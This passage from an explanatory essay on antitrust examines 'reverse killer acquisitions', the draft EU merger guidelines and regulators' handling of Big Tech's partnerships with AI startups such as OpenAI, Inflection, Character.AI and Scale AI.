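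The difference matters for reverse killer acquisitions. Suppose a gatekeeper is developing a card reader and wants to buy a startup that already sells one. On the narrower reading, the shield would protect the deal if the firms had no more than 40% of the market and at least three other firms had independent research projects of similar strength. That result is sensible, and the CMA cleared PayPal's purchase of iZettle for much the same reason.

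Now suppose the gatekeeper could build a card reader but has not started. Under the draft's first route, a deal could qualify for the shield if the two firms were not active in the same market or closely related ones, and were not expected to become so through their research projects. A gatekeeper with no project might therefore qualify. The Commission could still object that the markets were closely related, and the draft had a separate test for overlapping research capabilities, but a buyer that never started a project would be harder to catch than one that had.

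A rule based on gatekeeper status would also miss PayPal, Sabre and Adobe, which are among the companies in the best-known cases but are not gatekeepers. The draft's exception for startup purchases was open to a firm already in the market if it was neither a gatekeeper nor the largest firm there. Such a firm could therefore buy a startup with a promising research project and drop its own existing product, even if few competitors remained. The exception did not apply if both firms' products were still in development. In that case, at least three other firms with comparable independent projects had to remain.

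Wolters Kluwer expects the Commission to examine most startup purchases by leading firms under a different theory, "entrenchment", which applies when a dominant firm acquires assets that make it harder for others to challenge its position. The theory is useful when, for example, a search company buys a startup whose data would protect its search business. But a reverse killer acquisition can do harm in the startup's market without making the buyer's main business any safer. Under the draft, assets with no plausible connection to the core market could not strengthen the buyer's position there.

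The Commission also wanted to make some mergers easier. In *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (2026), Commission president Ursula von der Leyen presented the draft as a way to build "Europe's next champions". Cleary Gottlieb expected the overall effect to be neutral, with stricter review for companies that have entrenched market power and more favourable treatment for some deals that increase efficiency.

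### How much influence did the column have?

These reforms partly agree with the column, but this does not show that it caused them. Before May 2020, the CMA was already investigating whether acquisitions stopped buyers from entering markets themselves. The column quotes US guidelines from 2010 that covered a merged firm's reduced incentive to continue developing a product or to start a new one. The American preference for internal growth goes back to a Supreme Court judgment of 1963. Cleary Gottlieb traces the EU's entrenchment theory to the Commission's decision to block Booking's purchase of the travel company eTraveli.

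The column's influence on the debate among economists is easier to document. Bishop and Lewis replied to it, and De Barsy, Bottan and Gautier mentioned its idea in later studies.

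## Does the idea fit Big Tech's deals with AI startups?

Writers on AI deals have seldom used the term "reverse killer acquisition". The clearest link to the 2020 column is in *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage* by Caffarra (2024), who co-wrote the column. She cites it when she says that tech companies still prefer "buy" to "build", partly because some skills and technology would take them too long to develop.

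She objects that the largest companies combine their chips, computing power, data and money to occupy new markets before anyone else can. She calls this the "weaponization of scaled complements" and wants authorities to adopt it as a theory of harm. It is almost the opposite of the 2020 theory, because she sees the platform's own move into a new market as the problem. She doesn't argue that AI deals end the buyers' own projects.

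Other accounts are closer to the older worry about killer acquisitions than to the column. *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions* (Kazimirov, 2025) describes AI startups whose ability to innovate threatens the large tech companies. PYMNTS, summarising a related article by Kazimirov, compares the resulting deals to killer acquisitions.

### Reverse acquihires

An acquihire is the purchase of a company to get its staff. In a reverse acquihire, the large firm hires the key staff and licenses the technology but does not buy the company. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, lists five notable AI deals of this kind in 2024 and 2025. She cites a New York Times report in which people involved said they wanted to avoid regulatory scrutiny.

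Despite the similar names, "reverse acquihire" describes the legal form of a deal, while "reverse killer acquisition" describes what happens to the buyer's own work. If a platform hires a startup's team and then closes its own competing project, the deal is both. If it puts the new staff to work on that project, the deal is only a reverse acquihire. Sabre's bid for Farelogix was an ordinary purchase that would probably have ended Sabre's own effort, which would make it only a reverse killer acquisition. Apple's purchase of Fleetsmith was neither.

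Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI is typical of Big Tech's deals with AI startups. Two engineers had left Google to found the chatbot company because they thought Google was moving too slowly. Google hired them back with 30 of the startup's 130 employees and paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence. Character.AI then stopped developing its own models because it could not afford to train them, according to Haekens. Google continued to develop its Gemini models.

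The column's wording is loose enough to cover this deal, but the independent effort that ended was Character.AI's, not Google's.

### What the authorities decided

Since late 2023, authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI developers and large tech companies. They found that nearly all of them fell outside merger law, according to Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*. The main decisions were:

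| Deal | Authority | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/OpenAI | UK | Not a new merger, because Microsoft's influence had not become control |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | EU | Not a merger, because Microsoft did not control OpenAI |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | Germany | Not subject to merger control |
| Microsoft/Inflection | UK | A merger, but cleared because harm to competition was unlikely |
| Microsoft/Inflection | EU | No full review, because the referral from member states ended |
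| Microsoft/Inflection | Brazil | Review ordered, because the deal worked like an ordinary acquisition |
| Amazon/Anthropic | UK | Not reviewable, because the deal was below the legal thresholds |
| Google/Character.AI | Brazil | Outside merger control |

Merger law's emphasis on control fits poorly with the reverse killer theory, because a platform can lose its reason to build a product without controlling the startup that makes one. A good licence might be enough. UK law is more flexible than most, since acquiring "material influence" over another company's policy can count as a merger. But the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) considered whether Microsoft had moved from material influence to control. Once a company has acquired influence, later investments may not give the CMA another chance to review the deal.

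US law might apply to some of these arrangements, because it covers purchases of assets as well as shares. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) cites an exclusive licence to distribute a television series, which was examined as a merger. An authority would still have to prove that a licence had made the buyer give something up.

### Did OpenAI replace Microsoft's own models?

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in return for a share of its profits, according to Fortune (2024). It also became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power and received an exclusive licence to its technology. Of all the AI deals, this one was the most likely to lead a platform not to build its own models.

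Microsoft had the money, the data centres and people who could build models. Van der Veer and Bostoen (2024), in *Two Views on Regulating Competition in Generative AI*, report that Microsoft's Phi-2 model outperformed Meta's Llama with less than half as many parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. But Phi-2 was a small model, so its performance does not show that Microsoft could have matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

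The partnership did not end Microsoft's own efforts either. In March 2025 the CMA noted that Microsoft was developing its own foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. Windows Central's *Microsoft's OpenAI "tech bromance" dodges UK merger probe* described this work as an attempt to break away from OpenAI. By June 2026, after OpenAI had won the right to work with other cloud providers, Microsoft was reportedly looking for startups to strengthen its in-house AI, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Eyes AI Startup Acquisitions as It Looks Beyond OpenAI*.

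The partnership may still have delayed or shrunk Microsoft's own effort. A company that can already use the best models has less reason to spend billions building equivalent ones. Microsoft became more interested in its own models as the partnership loosened, which fits this account. But it had already hired Inflection's team in March 2024, and it might have expanded its own work because AI had become more valuable. Distinguishing between these explanations would require Microsoft's internal budgets and plans.

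Microsoft's stake in OpenAI probably matters less than the licence. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Under the method the CMA used for Amazon and Deliveroo, Microsoft would lose 27p through its stake for every £1 of profit it took from OpenAI, so it would keep most of the gain from competing.

If Microsoft had built a leading model alone, it would probably have competed with OpenAI's. Customers already had some choice between the two companies because Microsoft sells an assistant, Copilot, but Copilot relied on OpenAI's technology. A separate Microsoft model would have let them choose between independent models. That extra choice would matter less because Google and Anthropic also make leading models.

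### Would OpenAI have succeeded without a platform?

Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, takes a much more favourable view of these partnerships, arguing that they are most likely an efficient division of labour in which platforms supply money and computing power while other companies develop models and applications. Van der Veer and Bostoen similarly say that OpenAI and Anthropic could build advanced models only with computing power from one of the three main cloud companies.

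The worked example above gave the startup an 80% chance of succeeding on its own, which may be far too high for an AI developer that can't pay for its computing. Suppose instead that this chance is *q*, the platform's own project has a 50% chance of succeeding, and the platform drops its project after the deal. Consumers can then expect 20 + 50*q* without the deal and 38 with it, so the deal helps them if *q* is below 36%.

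The partnership looks even better if the platform keeps building its own product. If the startup has a 95% chance of success and the platform has a 50% chance, the expected benefit to consumers is 67.5. That is better than having no deal, unless the startup already had at least a 95% chance of succeeding alone. The calculation generously assumes that the two partners would compete as hard as unconnected companies.

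The column counts only benefits that require the deal, and a startup might be able to rent computing power instead. An ordinary cloud contract would not require exclusivity or a share of profits, but the startup would need a lot of money to pay for it. OpenAI later raised funds from other investors, including Thrive Capital, and arranged extra capacity through Stargate, a project backed by SoftBank, Oracle and MGX. But it had a famous product by then, and an unproven lab can't get the same terms.

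Big Tech also supplied two-thirds of the funds that AI startups raised in 2023, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025). Vaithyanathan worries that a supplier can learn about a competing lab's plans through billing and access to the lab's board, and that labs become tied to the infrastructure they choose early on. These concerns about dependence are serious, and they apply whether or not the platform has given up its own models.

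### Inflection made Microsoft's effort larger

In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders of Inflection, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, together with most of its staff. Inflection developed foundation models and a consumer chatbot, and investors had valued it at $4 billion. Haekens reports that Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

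Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's in-house AI work. Fortune interpreted the deal as an attempt to rely less on OpenAI, a motive that is hard to reconcile with a reverse killer acquisition. Microsoft might otherwise have hired different engineers and competed with Inflection, but it would have had its own AI effort either way. It was Inflection that changed course, and it now mainly licenses its technology to other companies.

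In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA treated the deal as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought Inflection. This precedent means that a reverse acquihire does not automatically escape review in the UK. The CMA cleared the deal in Phase 1. Foschi, in *CMA clear Microsoft's hiring of former Inflection employees after phase 1 review*, says the CMA relied on strong competition in foundation models and Inflection's weakness as a competitor.

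Foschi wrote this for Charles River Associates (CRA), whose team on the case included Oliver Latham, one of the economists who counted the 409 tech purchases. CRA also advised Microsoft in the UK's OpenAI inquiry, according to the firm's *CMA closes its merger inquiry into the Microsoft/OpenAI partnership*.

Caffarra thinks the CMA asked the wrong question, because market shares in a new industry are a poor guide to future power, and control of chips, computing and data matters much more. This is a good objection to judging young companies by their current sales, but it is weaker for Inflection. The startup had raised $1.3 billion a few months before the deal, and Caffarra herself calls the $650 million a "significant climbdown", so it may already have been struggling.

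The European Commission never fully reviewed Microsoft's deal. Caffarra says that it ended its inquiry in September 2024 after losing a court case over Illumina's purchase of Grail, a cancer-testing company. That case concerned the Commission's power to review deals that national authorities refer to it, so the end of the inquiry is not evidence either way about whether Microsoft's deal was harmless.

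### Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta invested $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares and labels the data that developers use to train models. Scale's chief executive and a few top researchers moved to Meta, but the company continued to operate.

Meta was already building AI models, but Scale did not sell competing models. The Scale deal would be a reverse killer acquisition only if Meta had been planning its own data-labelling business and then dropped it. If Meta had only been developing labelling tools for its own use, other companies would have lost little when it stopped.

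The deal more plausibly harmed Meta's competitors. Google had been Scale's largest client, and both Google and OpenAI ended their contracts because they feared that Meta would see confidential information, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both companies therefore lost an independent supplier. How much this hurt them depends on how easily they could find another, and their decision to leave suggests they had alternatives. Scale cut 200 jobs the following month. Vaithyanathan does not name Meta's investment among the reviewed deals.

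Google's deal with Windsurf a month later is closer to the buy-versus-build question. Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's AI coding technology and hire its founders and core technical team. Another AI startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Applying the 2020 theory would mean finding out whether Google cut back a competing coding tool of its own because of the deal.

### Caffarra's later view of merger control

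In 2020 Caffarra wanted merger control to be tougher, but by 2026 she seemed to expect very little from it. In a speech in March 2026, published as Escape Forward's *Growth Imperative and Economic Outcomes vs Sacred Cows*, she said that European authorities spend their time on routine mergers, block one a year or fewer, and accept remedies that mostly do "not much". She also dismissed the new EU merger guidelines, then in preparation, because she thought officials already considered future competition in fast-changing industries.

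Caffarra (2026) was even harsher in September. In *Modernizing European Competition Policy*, she predicted that the wider reform of EU competition policy would bring "no change whatsoever". She wrote that every case against Big Tech had been a waste of time because none had helped new entrants or changed the structure of the market. In her account, Europe had spent 15 years trying to correct Big Tech's conduct when the real source of its power was infrastructure.

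She clearly no longer regards merger review as an adequate answer to Big Tech, though she doesn't call for abolishing it. She would rather have Europe build its own digital infrastructure, and in the March speech she supported reserving 20–30% of public spending on IT services for European suppliers. She also has a stake in that alternative. GRIP's *IAPP EU Data Protection Congress 2025* reports that she now leads EuroStack, an industry group that promotes European technology.

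Her verdict is too broad if it applies to merger control in general. The CMA's decision stopped Sabre from buying Farelogix, and Figma stayed independent after Adobe dropped its bid. But Sabre and Adobe were not among the five giants, and the two cases did not make it easier to challenge one of them.

For AI startups, her emphasis on infrastructure shows a limit of the 2020 proposal. If an authority blocks a partnership, the startup still needs computing power. As long as only a few platforms can supply enough of it, the startup will probably have to buy it from one of them.
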